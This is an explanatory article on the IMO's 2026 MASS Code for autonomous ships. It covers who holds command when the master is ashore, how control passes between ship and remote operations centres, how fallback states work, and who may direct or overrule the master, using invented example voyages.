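# Human oversight of autonomous vessels: who holds command, who supervises, and who checks them

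## What is an autonomous vessel, and who takes part in running one?

A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for international shipping. IMO (2018) introduced it as a working definition when it began to study how its existing rules would fit such ships, and the same wording now appears in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The Code is voluntary for now, which is why its provisions use the word "should".

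The definition is broad enough to cover both an uncrewed freighter whose software picks a course around other traffic and a crewed ship whose engines an engineer runs from an office. According to the Code's preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS; the ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces work the onboard crew would otherwise do. This test leaves some cases unclear, since an ordinary autopilot also took over work from a helmsman. In practice, the Code applies when the flag State administration, meaning the government authority of the State where the ship is registered, judges that compliance with the older rules is impracticable or insufficient.

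### One ship, many functions

Autonomous vessels are regulated function by function rather than as whole ships. A function is one or more tasks needed to operate the ship, such as navigating, running the machinery, detecting a fire or mooring. IMO calls a process autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. The term "control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Software may therefore do part of a job, such as tracking nearby ships and proposing a turn, while a person makes the decision. Remote operation means that a person operates the function from outside the ship.

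Navigation alone has four sub-functions: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and executing and monitoring the route. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A designer can automate any of these sub-functions and leave the rest to people.

So one ship may have automated navigation, an engine room run from shore and a crew for mooring. The Code should then govern the first two functions, while the mooring crew work much as they would on any other ship. DNV's briefing *IMO MSC 111* (2026) also notes that the Code applies to individual functions even when crew are on board for others. DNV is one of the large classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them.

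An autonomous ship needs a written concept of operations, which describes what the ship does, which functions are automated or remote, who or what performs each one, and who or what supervises it and from where. Under the Code, a supervising "agent" may be a human or a computer system, so software may supervise software, though a human master remains responsible for the whole ship.

### The older scale of four degrees

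Many accounts of autonomous shipping still begin with four degrees of autonomy. The scale belongs to IMO's regulatory scoping exercise, a review of its own treaties that ran from 2017 to 2021. Haynes Boone's *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, a law firm's paper, lists the degrees as follows:

- Degree One: a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support
- Degree Two: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board
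- Degree Three: a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board
- Degree Four: a fully autonomous ship

For each degree of autonomy, the reviewers asked whether existing agreements could already regulate the ship, whether they needed changes, or whether States had to negotiate new ones, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Explores Issues for Regulation of Autonomous Shipping*. The review ended by recommending a new goal-based instrument, which IMO then described as suitable for all four degrees.

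The Code that IMO later adopted contains no such scale, although the news site gCaptain reports that it "covers four degrees of autonomy", a common confusion. It matters because a Degree One ship with good decision support and a full crew may not be a MASS at all. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, credits the scale with giving the scoping exercise a common starting point but urges the industry to think in terms of operations instead. The text of the Code supports her view. A single number cannot describe a ship whose navigation, engines and mooring lines are each under separate control, or whose arrangements change between the harbour and the open sea.

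### A short voyage

Take an invented example, a small container ship that crosses overnight between two neighbouring countries.

Much of the work comes before departure. The Company is the business that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, IMO's rules on how shipping businesses manage safety. It keeps a safety management system, the written and audited procedures for running its ships safely, and should extend those procedures to cover the automated and remote functions. The flag State administration, or a recognized organization (usually a classification society) acting on its behalf, then certifies the ship. The remote operations centre (ROC), the place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, should also hold a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

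The ship leaves its berth at six in the evening. The master, the one person responsible for the ship's safe operation at a given time, is on the bridge with a local pilot, and four crew members handle the lines. The Code requires the master to be on board whenever crew or other people are. The engineer who runs the machinery works from the remote operations centre (ROC). She is a remote operator, a qualified person who operates some or all of the ship's functions from shore.

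Outside the harbour, a boat takes the pilot, the four crew members and the master off the ship. Command, which is legal responsibility and authority over the ship, then passes to a second master in the ROC. A voyage may have several masters, but only one at any moment. Control, the act of directing a function, passes separately to the navigation software, which a second remote operator supervises. IMO's conditions for transferring control are that no two locations should be able to exercise it at once, and that both the ship and the ROC should clearly display which location has it.

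In this example, a business separate from the Company runs the ROC and sells the service to several shipowners. The Code calls such a business a remote operation management company. If the flag State administration is satisfied, this business may keep its own safety management system for the ROC. That system should supplement the Company's system for the ship, and the ROC's certificate should make the relationship between the two clear. The master and the remote operators on duty may therefore be working under procedures from two businesses.

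Around midnight the ship enters the second country's waters, and the vessel traffic service, the shore station that monitors and advises shipping there, calls it by radio. The remote operator answers through the ship's own radio. Under the Code, the traffic service, the port and the pilot are "third parties", meaning that they deal with the ship but take no part in running it. A coastal State can still ask for more than the flag State did. In the resolution that adopted the Code, IMO urged governments to facilitate the operation of such ships provided they are satisfied that the ship complies with the Code, together with "any additional measures necessary" for safety within their jurisdictions.

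On 1 June 2026 the US Coast Guard issued a work instruction to its district commanders, marine inspectors and Captains of the Port (the officers in charge of safety in each port area). National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the instruction as risk-based guidance for evaluating uncrewed, autonomous and remotely controlled operations.

At dawn a boat brings a master and a mooring crew out to the ship, command returns on board, and they bring it alongside.

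### Three layers of oversight

The people and organizations involved in this voyage fall into three layers, based on how close they are to the ship and how fast they can act. This grouping is an aid to analysis and does not appear in the Code.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | Main means of oversight | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watch | Master, remote operators, onboard crew | Monitoring the ship, intervening, taking over a function | Seconds to hours |
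| The Company | The Company and, where there is one, the remote operation management company | Procedures, staffing, training, internal checks | Days to months |
| The State | Flag State administration, recognized organizations acting for it, port and coastal authorities | Certificates, surveys, operating conditions, access to waters and ports | Mostly months to years, but hours in a port |

The ROC is a place, so it does not appear in the table. The people on duty in it belong to the watch, and the business that employs them belongs to the Company layer. When somebody reports that "the ROC decided" to slow a ship, it matters whether they mean the watch or the company, because a remote operator on watch and a manager in the next room have different duties and authority.

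The State layer also has more than one chain of authority. A recognized organization is often a private body that does public work for the flag State, while a port authority answers to a different government and may never have seen the ship's concept of operations.

### When something fails

All three layers rely on limits that the Company and its designers set in advance. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate. It should cover the geographic area, the traffic, the weather, the communication links and the division of work between people and software. The Code's annex suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, network delay and the number of other ships within six nautical miles. Each automated or remote system also has narrower limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain.

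Suppose the container ship has two radars. Its envelope permits it to continue on one, provided that visibility stays above five nautical miles and speed below ten knots. It also requires a working link to the ROC for the whole crossing. (These figures are invented.)

Suppose a radar fails on a clear night. The remote operator receives an alert and reduces speed. The navigation system has lost an input it was designed to use, but the ship as a whole is still within its operational envelope. This is a degraded state, which the Code treats as part of normal operation, and the voyage can continue.

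An hour later the satellite link drops. Connectivity should survive any single failure, so the ship should have a second route to shore, but suppose this is a mobile network and the ship is out of range. The ship's envelope requires that someone ashore can see and steer it. Nobody now can, so the ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state, a condition defined in advance for such cases. The software might slow the ship to a few knots, keep it clear of traffic and hold it in open water until the link returns. In shallower water it might drop the anchor, which under the Code should work without anyone on board. The designers should have tested the response beforehand and shown that it does not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

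If the engine then also stops and the ship drifts towards a shipping lane, the fallback state has failed too. A contingency plan should take over at this point. ROC staff might alert the coastguard and the traffic service, warn nearby ships and send for a tug. Under the Code, a system is in an "unsafe state" when it is operating outside the envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

Whether a fault leads to a degraded state or a fallback state depends on how the Company defined the envelope. Another ship might be allowed to sail for twenty minutes without a link, and for that ship a short outage would be a degraded state. A wider envelope produces fewer fallbacks and leaves more to the software, so approving the envelope is an important act of oversight. IMO also uses the terms inconsistently in one passage on system design, where "fallback state" means that a system carries on at reduced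 performance after a failure. Elsewhere in the Code, that would be a degraded state.

The master is responsible for the ship at all times and should have the means to intervene when necessary, but a master ashore can do nothing to the ship directly while the link is down. What happens then depends on decisions people made months earlier, when they designed and approved the fallback response.

### Legal standing and timetable

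IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code on 22 May 2026, at the end of its 111th session, and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. The Code covers cargo ships to which chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) applies, and their ROCs. It does not cover passenger ships, cargo high-speed craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. The Committee also invited governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

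The Code is voluntary, but these ships must still comply with SOLAS and IMO's other mandatory instruments, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Code supplements those instruments where they assume a crew on board or do not adequately cover automated and remote functions.

IMO plans to make the code mandatory. The roadmap it published after the session schedules work on the mandatory version for 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, probably through a new chapter of SOLAS. In the meantime, States and companies are to collect operating data in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. DNV's briefing is more cautious, giving January 2032 as the earliest possible date and reporting that the Committee itself recognised that the timetable may need another look. It also reports that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before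 the experience-building phase is complete, so IMO may adopt the rules before some of the evidence meant to inform them is available.

The Committee's 112th session has not yet met, so it has not changed any of this. The letter of invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), schedules the meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026 and lists the amendments up for adoption, none of which concerns the Code. For autonomous ships, the Committee plans to re-establish a working group, which will draw up the framework for the experience-building phase.

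## Who is in command when the master is ashore?

Under the Code the master is in command, whether on the bridge or in an office ashore. IMO kept the post of master, which older treaties already define. But those treaties were written on the assumption that the master lived on the ship, and some of a master's duties are hard to perform from shore.

### The master's authority in existing law

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges each flag State to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 prohibits the owner, the charterer, the Company and anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the master, in his or her professional judgement, considers necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. Section 5 of the ISM Code requires the Company to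 establish in its safety management system that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution, and may ask the Company for help.

The authority is "overriding" mainly in relation to the master's own employer. A Company can set the schedule and replace a master it distrusts, but it cannot forbid the master to slow down in fog. (Orders from coastal States are a separate matter.)

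UNCLOS requires the flag State's arrangement to produce qualified and effective control, but does not make the bridge the legal source of command, as da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A flag State can use the MASS Code to assess whether command from shore still produces that control. But da Luz warns that a voluntary Code is not automatically one of the "generally accepted" international rules that article 94 requires States to follow. The ISM Code is tied more closely to the ship, since it places the statement of the master's authority in the safety management system "operating on board". Under the MASS Code, the Company should also run that system at the remote operations centre and preserve the master's overriding authority in it.

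Qualifications are a harder problem than location. Masters normally qualify under the STCW Convention, IMO's treaty on training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. According to MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping*, STCW applies to seafarers on an autonomous ship but not to operators and masters at a ROC, so the Code had to cover their training and certificates. Under the Code, remote operators "at any level of responsibility" should be qualified to at least the STCW standard. That phrase presumably includes masters, but the Code does not define "master", and its definition of onboard crew covers only a master who is physically aboard.

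### What the Code keeps and what it changes

A joint working group of three IMO committees, responsible for safety, legal questions and port formalities, settled the main points in April 2023. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) reports that the group agreed a human master should be responsible for a MASS whatever its level of autonomy. The master might not need to be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. IMO's Code now includes all of these points, along with a rule that a MASS has only one master at a time.

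An earlier draft of the Code gave the master "ultimate responsibility and authority over any operational decisions", but the matching sentence in the adopted Code mentions only responsibility. The shorter wording appears in *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), a draft submission to IMO that Germany circulated among EU governments. Germany sponsored it with the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), the seafarers' unions' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The sponsors described the change as a simplification. It removes less of the master's authority than it appears to, because SOLAS V/34-1 still binds everyone and the provisions on safety management retain the master's overriding authority.

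The Code also gives the master some control over the voyage plan. Navigation software should not be able to use a plan, or any change to one, until the master has checked and approved it. If the software draws up the plan itself, it should present it in a form the master can approve. During the voyage the software may depart from the planned route within limits people have set beforehand, and it should alert the master when conditions call for leaving the plan. So it can turn to avoid a fishing boat on its own, but should not decide by itself to pass on the other side of an island.

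The master should also receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. The operator in charge of a task acknowledges or silences its alerts, and other stations may display them for information.

"At all times" is harder to satisfy ashore than on a conventional ship, where the master sleeps a short walk from the bridge and the officer of the watch calls if something is wrong. A master ashore who drives home after a shift is neither on board nor at a ROC, the only two places the Code mentions. On a literal reading, the master must either sleep at the centre or hand over command at the end of every shift. The Code allows for shift changes, since it covers transfers "within a ROC", but a ten-day crossing on twelve-hour shifts would involve about twenty changes of command, while a conventional ship normally has none.

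### Three masters on one voyage

Suppose an uncrewed container ship makes a three-day passage. Aas commands it from the bridge until it clears the harbour. Bakker then takes command from a ROC in the same country, followed by Costa from a ROC in another. Aas flies ahead to the destination and takes the ship into port.

Before departure, Aas checks and approves the voyage plan. Both centres should have access to the plan and be on the list of approved centres in the ship's records by then. Adding a centre to the list may require a further survey, so the Company cannot simply hand the ship over to a third centre mid-voyage if the second is short of staff.

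**From the ship to the first centre.** Under the Code, Bakker should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness, and should be "fully familiar" with the ship and the ROC before he assumes responsibility. IMO set no minimum time for this, so the Company's procedures have to. Bakker might spend an hour at his station while Aas still commands, reviewing the list of defects, the weather and the traffic, and checking that the radar picture ashore matches hers. It would be prudent to pass control of navigation first, while Aas is still on the bridge and can take over if the link is poor, and to pass command only afterwards.

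Aas then has to leave the ship. If she hands over command first, she is still aboard while the new master is ashore, contrary to the rule that the master should be aboard whenever anyone else is. If she leaves first, the master is in a launch, which is neither the ship nor a ROC. Neither order strictly complies with the Code. The gap lasts minutes and a sensible flag State will accept one order or the other, but the procedure should specify which.

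**From one centre to the other.** Costa needs the same preparation. The two centres and the ship should be able to synchronize all necessary information, and the ship should stay under control throughout the handover. If Costa is unhappy with the radar picture, she should not accept, and Bakker remains master even if his shift has ended. If she accepts, she takes over a voyage plan that Aas approved. The Code requires her to approve any changes to the plan but not to reapprove the plan itself, although a careful Company would have her review it.

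The Code also provides for safe transfer during a failure or emergency at a centre, which is hard to reconcile with the provision on sufficient time. If a fire forces Bakker to evacuate, Costa cannot have her hour to catch up before taking over. Until she is ready, Bakker is apparently still the responsible master, but may have no screen. The Company could keep a standby master who has followed the voyage from the start, or the ship could enter a fallback state while Costa catches up.

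The provision on preparing the new master applies where command passes "to or within a ROC, or between ROCs", but it does not mention a transfer from a ROC to a master on board. This looks like an oversight, because Germany's draft was meant to cover any combination. Another provision, that onboard crew should have ample time and sufficient information before they assume responsibility, partly covers this case. Aas needs both the time and the information, since she last saw the ship three days earlier and does not know what has broken since.

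### When somebody is on board

In 2023, the joint working group's position was that whether the master had to be aboard would depend on the technology and on "the human presence on board, if any". The Code is stricter and says the master should be aboard whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Governments chose this rule deliberately. An earlier draft had it in square brackets, which IMO uses for text that is not yet agreed, and the 2025 proposal recommended removing the brackets. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* (2026) reports that the Maritime Safety Committee then reaffirmed the rule while finalizing the Code.

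The Nautical Institute had worried for years about the master being ashore. Seaways' *MASS*, an article on the Institute's website, presents the location of the master and crew as a critical safety concern and argues for adequate crewing as a precaution. When the joint working group first met in 2022, the term MASS could still refer to "uncrewed vessels with humans onboard", according to the article.

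Entry into enclosed spaces shows why the concern is reasonable. Air in a tank can kill within minutes, so somebody has to check that the tank is safe before anyone goes in. Germany's draft names this as a task that a remote operator should not sign off. The sponsors dealt with it through a separate provision on tasks that need a person on the spot. They rejected an earlier clause giving onboard crew overriding authority over remote operators, arguing that it would confuse the lines of authority and could compromise the master's position.

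Suppose the engine of the uncrewed ship fails far from land and the Company sends two technicians by boat. The Code classes people on board for maintenance as third parties, not crew, but they are still "persons on board", so a master should go with them and take command on the ship. That means another person has to make a risky transfer at sea. It also affects the ship's design, because a master on board should have the means to intervene. A ship that may ever carry technicians therefore needs a position on board from which a master can control it, even if it has no conventional bridge.

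An uncrewed ship that takes a pilot aboard in the usual way also needs a master aboard, because the pilot counts as a person on board. On a literal reading of the rule, a stowaway would count too. A pilot who advises from the ROC or elsewhere ashore would not trigger the rule, although local pilotage law may not allow that.

People rescued from the sea are the hardest case, because nobody can arrange for a master to be aboard when they arrive. The Code is inconsistent here. Its search and rescue chapter provides for equipment that works without a crew and a way for rescued people to communicate with a ROC, so its drafters clearly had in mind a ship with no master aboard.

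The rule could be read narrowly to exclude rescued people and stowaways, because its stated purpose is the safety of "personnel and operations" and a shipwrecked fisherman is not personnel. But "crew or persons" must cover somebody besides the crew, most obviously technicians, so they and probably pilots would remain within the rule. An earlier draft also provided for a designated "onboard responsible person" with defined authority, which might have been a workable compromise for short repair visits. The 2025 proposal replaced this post with an emergency plan, and the adopted Code has no such post. The mandatory version of the Code should at least contain an express exception for people in distress.

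### The duty to rescue

UNCLOS article 98 requires States to make the masters of their ships assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea. A master who learns that people are in distress must go to them as fast as possible, where that can reasonably be expected. SOLAS puts a similar duty directly on the master, who must record the reason for any decision not to go.

The duty to assist under article 98 applies only as far as the master can help without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers. On an uncrewed ship only the ship is at risk, so its master has fewer grounds for refusing than the master of a crewed ship. However, an uncrewed ship can usually give much less help.

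Suppose a fishing boat sinks at night, twelve miles from the container ship, while Bakker is in command. The distress call has to reach him through the ship's radio. He has to approve a change to the voyage plan, and the ship has to find a liferaft in the dark and come alongside without running it down. On a conventional ship, the crew would then rig nets and ladders and climb down to anyone too weak to hold on. On this ship, the rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew, so in practice cold and exhausted people have to use it themselves. Even a ship designed to carry no one needs somewhere to shelter survivors until it can deliver them to a place of safety. Under the Code, the ship and the ROC should have a ship-specific plan and procedures for rescuing and sheltering survivors.

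The operational envelope can conflict with the master's duty to rescue. If the raft is drifting in shallow water or heavy seas beyond the envelope, the ship should enter a fallback state, which may mean stopping when the law requires the master to proceed. The Code's provisions on fallback contain no exception for rescue. The Company can reduce the conflict by planning for rescue when it defines the envelope, but it cannot foresee every casualty.

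Da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases where someone holds a responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. He argues that in a rescue this gap can become a breach of the law of the sea, because appointing a master achieves nothing if the ship and the ROC cannot carry out the assistance. He recommends that States test rescue without onboard crew during the experience-building phase. A ship that cannot lift anyone out of the water can still relay radio calls, light the scene and shelter a raft from the wind. Whether that satisfies article 98 probably depends on what the master could reasonably have done with that ship. Whether a flag State should have approved a ship that could do so little is a separate question, which remains open.

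### One master for several ships

The Code does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for, although it does limit the number of masters per ship. In 2023 the joint working group agreed that a master may be responsible for several MASS at the same time "under certain conditions", and left the committees to work out those conditions. The Maritime Safety Committee concurred at its 107th session.

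There is a legal case for letting ships share a master. UNCLOS requires each ship to be in the charge of a master, and two ships with the same master would still satisfy that wording. The Code also provides for a ROC that operates several ships. Each ship should have its own safe manning document, the official statement of the minimum staff it needs, and the ROC should have an overall watchkeeping plan. The practical case is that a master ashore has little to do during a quiet ocean crossing, and a Company that must keep a master at the ROC around the clock will want to spread the cost.

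The shipmasters' and seafarers' bodies did not reject shared masters outright. With the other sponsors of Germany's draft, they argued that IMO had never discussed the conditions in detail, although the point was critical to defining the master's duties in routine work and emergencies. They therefore wanted the voluntary Code to keep to existing manning principles, and any work on shared masters to wait for the experience-building phase. The adopted Code has no provision on the matter, which is close to what they asked for. IFSMA does not appear to object to command from shore as such. Its notice of the Code's adoption, *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), repeats without criticism that the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board.

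Emergencies are the best argument for their caution. Once an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. Suppose Costa commands three ships and one catches fire. She has to devote herself to that ship, so the other two need new masters, who should be fully familiar with them before taking over. The same happens if technicians board one of the three, because she would have to join them. If she keeps command of all three, she has to use the judgement that SOLAS protects to choose which ship gets her attention.

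Sharing a master therefore looks workable only with relief masters on duty who already know the other ships, which reduces the saving. (Experiments are needed to establish how many ships one person can watch.) For now the decision lies with flag States, which issue the manning documents and must be satisfied that each ship really is in a master's charge. If Costa's ships fly different flags, each of those States should approve the ROC's overall watchkeeping plan, so any one of them could block the arrangement.

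## Who may direct or overrule the person in command?

Private parties and public authorities can give a master orders without taking command. Private parties such as the Company and the charterer decide where the ship goes, what it carries and who commands it, but they may not stop the master from doing what he or she judges necessary for safety. Public authorities can give legally binding orders in their own ports and waters, and a master needs a safety reason to disobey a navigational order.

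The SOLAS rule about private parties protects only decisions that are necessary for safety. A manager who orders a ship to sail despite a storm forecast and against the master's judgement restricts such a decision, but one who keeps the ship in port because of the forecast usually does not. People can still disagree about which choice is safe, since slowing down in a busy channel, for example, may cause a collision.

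### The Company, its managers and the charterer

Under IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, the Company should define the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety. A fleet manager therefore has whatever authority the Company's procedures give, except over decisions reserved for the master. The SOLAS rule, which the website Ship Inspection reproduces, covers "taking or executing" a decision. "Executing" matters more when the master is ashore. A manager who lets the master decide to turn, but has somebody block the master's login, has prevented the master from executing the decision. The UK Government's *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* used nearly the same words and named the ship's manager alongside the owner and charterer.

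A charterer hires the ship or its cargo space. Under English law, a time charterer may give orders about the ship's employment, but the master decides on navigation. In *Hill Harmony* (2000), the House of Lords treated the choice of ocean route as employment, so a shipowner was in breach when its masters took a longer route across the Pacific without a good safety reason.

Contracts can put pressure on masters to defer to a charterer. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, published one from the short-sea trade about charters that required ships to berth starboard side to the quay whatever the wind, tide or current. The reporter said that ships were damaged as a result, that masters who asked for more tugs faced an "inquisition", and that those who refused the charterer's instructions faced removal. A single anonymous report cannot establish how common this is.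 But the International Group of P&I Clubs, which represents marine insurers, also acknowledges in its *Guidance notes for videos* that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions, and suggests that shore managers assure them of support beforehand.

Section 4 of the ISM Code gives the designated person ashore direct access to the highest level of management, but no power to command the master. The designated person's job is to monitor safety on each ship and secure enough resources and support from shore. AFCAN, the French shipmasters' association, argues that "highest level" includes the people who control the money, and that the designated person is a link to the whole crew, not just the master. On that reading, a remote operator who sees a manager pressuring the master could go straight to the designated person. The designated person could take the matter to the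 chief executive, but could not cancel the manager's order unless the Company's procedures gave them that power.

If a separate business runs the ROC, managers at two companies may instruct the same master. The ROC company's safety management system should supplement the Company's, which suggests that the Company's system prevails in a conflict, but IMO did not expressly say so. The Company should document how it divides the tasks, and under the ISM Code it should periodically check anyone doing delegated safety work. SOLAS also binds the ROC company, because its rule covers "any other person".

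The question is harder when two ships with different owners need the same spare remote operator at once. Each master has authority only over his or her own ship, so neither can claim the operator over the other. Someone at the company running the remote operations centre (ROC) has to choose, and the overall watchkeeping plan that flag States approve for these centres is the sensible place to name that person.

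### Pilots, traffic services and States

A pilot usually directs the ship's movements while the master keeps command and can overrule the pilot. The Panama Canal is the best-known exception, since the pilot there has control of navigation. The usual relationship still holds on an autonomous ship if the pilot boards, because a master should then be aboard too. A pilot working from shore, however, might be advising a remote operator while the master sits in another room. The Company's procedures should then specify whether the operator acts directly on what the pilot says or waits for the master.

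What a master must do when a vessel traffic service calls from shore depends on the kind of message. The station can label a radio message as information, warning, advice or instruction. Advice leaves the choice with the master. IALA, the international organization that writes technical guidance for traffic services, points out in its draft *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020) that an instruction creates a legal obligation. However, IMO's standard radio phrases allow a master to depart from an instruction for safety reasons and report those reasons to the station. The IALA draft also repeats that the master keeps ultimate responsibility for safe navigation. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services* recounts that IMO issued guidelines in 1985 partly to allay fears that a shore station might encroach on the master's responsibility for navigation.

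By convention, an instruction from a vessel traffic service (VTS) specifies a result, such as staying out of a channel, and leaves the course and engine orders to those navigating the ship. Instructions to autonomous ships may not fit this convention. IALA's *Draft guideline on provision of VTS to autonomous and conventional ships* has a heading for instructing a ROC to take control of a fully autonomous ship when an unsafe situation is developing. Such an instruction would dictate who steers the ship, and a traffic officer is unlikely to know whether a sudden human takeover is safer than leaving the software in control. An instruction to keep clear of a tanker, for example, would leave that judgement with the master. IALA has not settled the matter, but it accepts in its *New draft guideline on VTS interaction with MASS* that the norms for issuing advice, warnings and instructions have to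 change.

A port State's main power is to detain a ship. SOLAS allows its officers to keep a ship in port until it can sail without danger. The master's overriding authority does not defeat the detention, because staying in port is rarely dangerous. The owner can appeal and claim compensation for undue delay. Because the MASS Code is still voluntary, an officer who finds that a ship does not meet it would have to base a detention on SOLAS or another binding rule.

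Coastal States can go further after a casualty. The 1969 Intervention Convention, which governments negotiated after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall, lets a State act beyond its territorial sea against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. The State can overrule the master and have the ship towed away, but its measures must be proportionate, and it should consult the flag State first unless there is no time. This is harder in practice with an uncrewed ship, because the master may be in a third country and nobody is on deck to take a towline. Under the Code, someone should be able to activate the emergency towing gear remotely, or the ship should do so automatically, where no other quick means exists.

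### When the master works in the employer's building

A manager who wants to pressure a master at sea has to call or write, and the master can end the call. In a ROC, the manager can stand in the same room and watch the same radar picture. The manager may then spot a vessel the watch has missed, and can get help at once if the master falls ill. But a quiet remark in a control room leaves less of a record than an email. A conventional ship's voyage data recorder captures talk on the bridge. The Code extends the recorder rules to every MASS and mentions them in connection with data kept at the ROC, but it does not expressly call for microphones there.

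Replacing a master is also much easier ashore. At sea, the Company normally waits for a port or promotes the chief officer by message. At a ROC, a relief master may be in the next room. The Code does not forbid removing a master in the middle of a watch, but the first master's decisions stand until the relief is ready to take over.

A manager who removes a master to stop a diversion arguably breaches SOLAS by preventing the master from carrying out a safety decision. But if the relief master assesses the same weather and honestly decides to carry on, it is hard to say whether anyone has broken the rule, and harder to prove that they have.

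Aviation offers a partial remedy. Since 1981, US rules have banned non-essential conversation on the flight deck during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. A ROC could likewise keep managers out of the control room during port approaches, close encounters and emergencies, and route their calls through one watch supervisor. The Code provides for protection against unauthorized access and does not require the Company to treat a fleet manager as authorized. The Company could also require a written reason for removing a master during a watch, with a copy sent to the designated person the same day.

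### When software and people disagree

People should be able to override the navigation software from any location that can control navigation, and the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the software. This is compatible with the rule of one control location at a time if several locations have the equipment but only one has it switched on. A master at a second ROC who wants to intervene would then have to take control from the first or order the remote operator there to act. The single-location rule must also apply to each function separately, because otherwise an engineer ashore could not run the machinery while somebody on the bridge steers.

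The question is harder to answer when a ship enters a fallback state. Suppose the ship leaves its operational envelope and the software begins stopping it, but the remote operator wants to keep moving because a ferry is approaching from astern. The Code provides for entry into the fallback state and for human override, but has no express rule on whether a person may override the fallback.

The text seems to favour the person. "Override" covers any function under autonomous or remote operation, and the master should have the means to intervene in any mode. However, engineers have tested the fallback response and assessed its risks, while a ship that continues outside both its envelope and any fallback state may be in what the Code calls an unsafe state. A reasonable compromise would let the operator adjust the manoeuvre, for instance by stopping a mile further on, but leave the decision to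 cancel the fallback state to the master. The ship's record should list the conditions for entering each fallback state and any order of priority among the states. The Company could add who may cancel each one.

After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, killing 71 people, aviation had to settle which instructions pilots should follow when they conflict. A collision-avoidance system had issued one crew an instruction to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending, on its own system's instruction. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system in such a conflict. This works because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions. A ship's fallback response is not coordinated with nearby vessels in this way, so the case for always obeying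 the software is weaker at sea.

If somebody hacks a ROC, a separate mechanism should isolate the centre and shut down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, or a separate control location should take over. In this case the usual priority is reversed, and the system has to ignore commands from the master's own desk because nobody can be sure who is sending them. The ship security plan should state where control goes next, and the hacked centre should reconnect only after somebody has validated its security.

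The Code does not specify who triggers the isolation. An intruder might disable a mechanism inside the ROC, while a manager could use one at the Company's head office against a master who refuses an order. Under ordinary security law in the US (§ 104.205 of the Code of Federal Regulations), security rules do not permit the Company to constrain the master's decisions on the safety and security of the vessel. Under SOLAS chapter XI-2, the master should give effect to safety requirements when they conflict with security requirements. A master who fears that isolation would put the ship aground could invoke this rule, but would need a way to prove his or her identity without relying on the compromised centre.

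### A disputed diversion

Suppose Bakker commands an uncrewed container ship from a ROC. The wind is rising, sensor readings suggest that some containers are working loose, and he wants to divert to a sheltered anchorage inside the ship's approved area. Dahl, a fleet manager at the Company, objects because the ship would lose its berth.

Bakker's decision to divert stands if, in his professional judgement, safety requires it. He approves the change to the voyage plan, and Dahl may not block it. Dahl can still send him a newer forecast or ask the sensor's maker whether it gives false readings, and Bakker should listen. If Bakker only wanted to save fuel, Dahl could overrule him, since that is a business decision. The Company could also start replacing Bakker, subject to the limits described above. The rules do not specify how sure Bakker must be about the containers.

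The route to the anchorage crosses a fairway in a coastal State's territorial sea. The traffic service instructs the ship to wait outside until a tanker has passed. This instruction overrides both Bakker and Dahl. Bakker could refuse if waiting would endanger the ship, but he would have to explain why. Here he can wait safely, so he does. Dahl has no standing to negotiate with the traffic service, although a traffic officer who has only the Company's telephone number might speak to him. Under existing practice, whoever answers the ship's radio is assumed to speak for the master.

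While the ship is waiting, its satellite connection slows and the camera picture begins to freeze. Bakker may continue only while the delay stays within the operational envelope. Dahl wants him to press on, since the tanker is nearly past, but within the envelope the choice is Bakker's. Neither man can widen the envelope during the watch.

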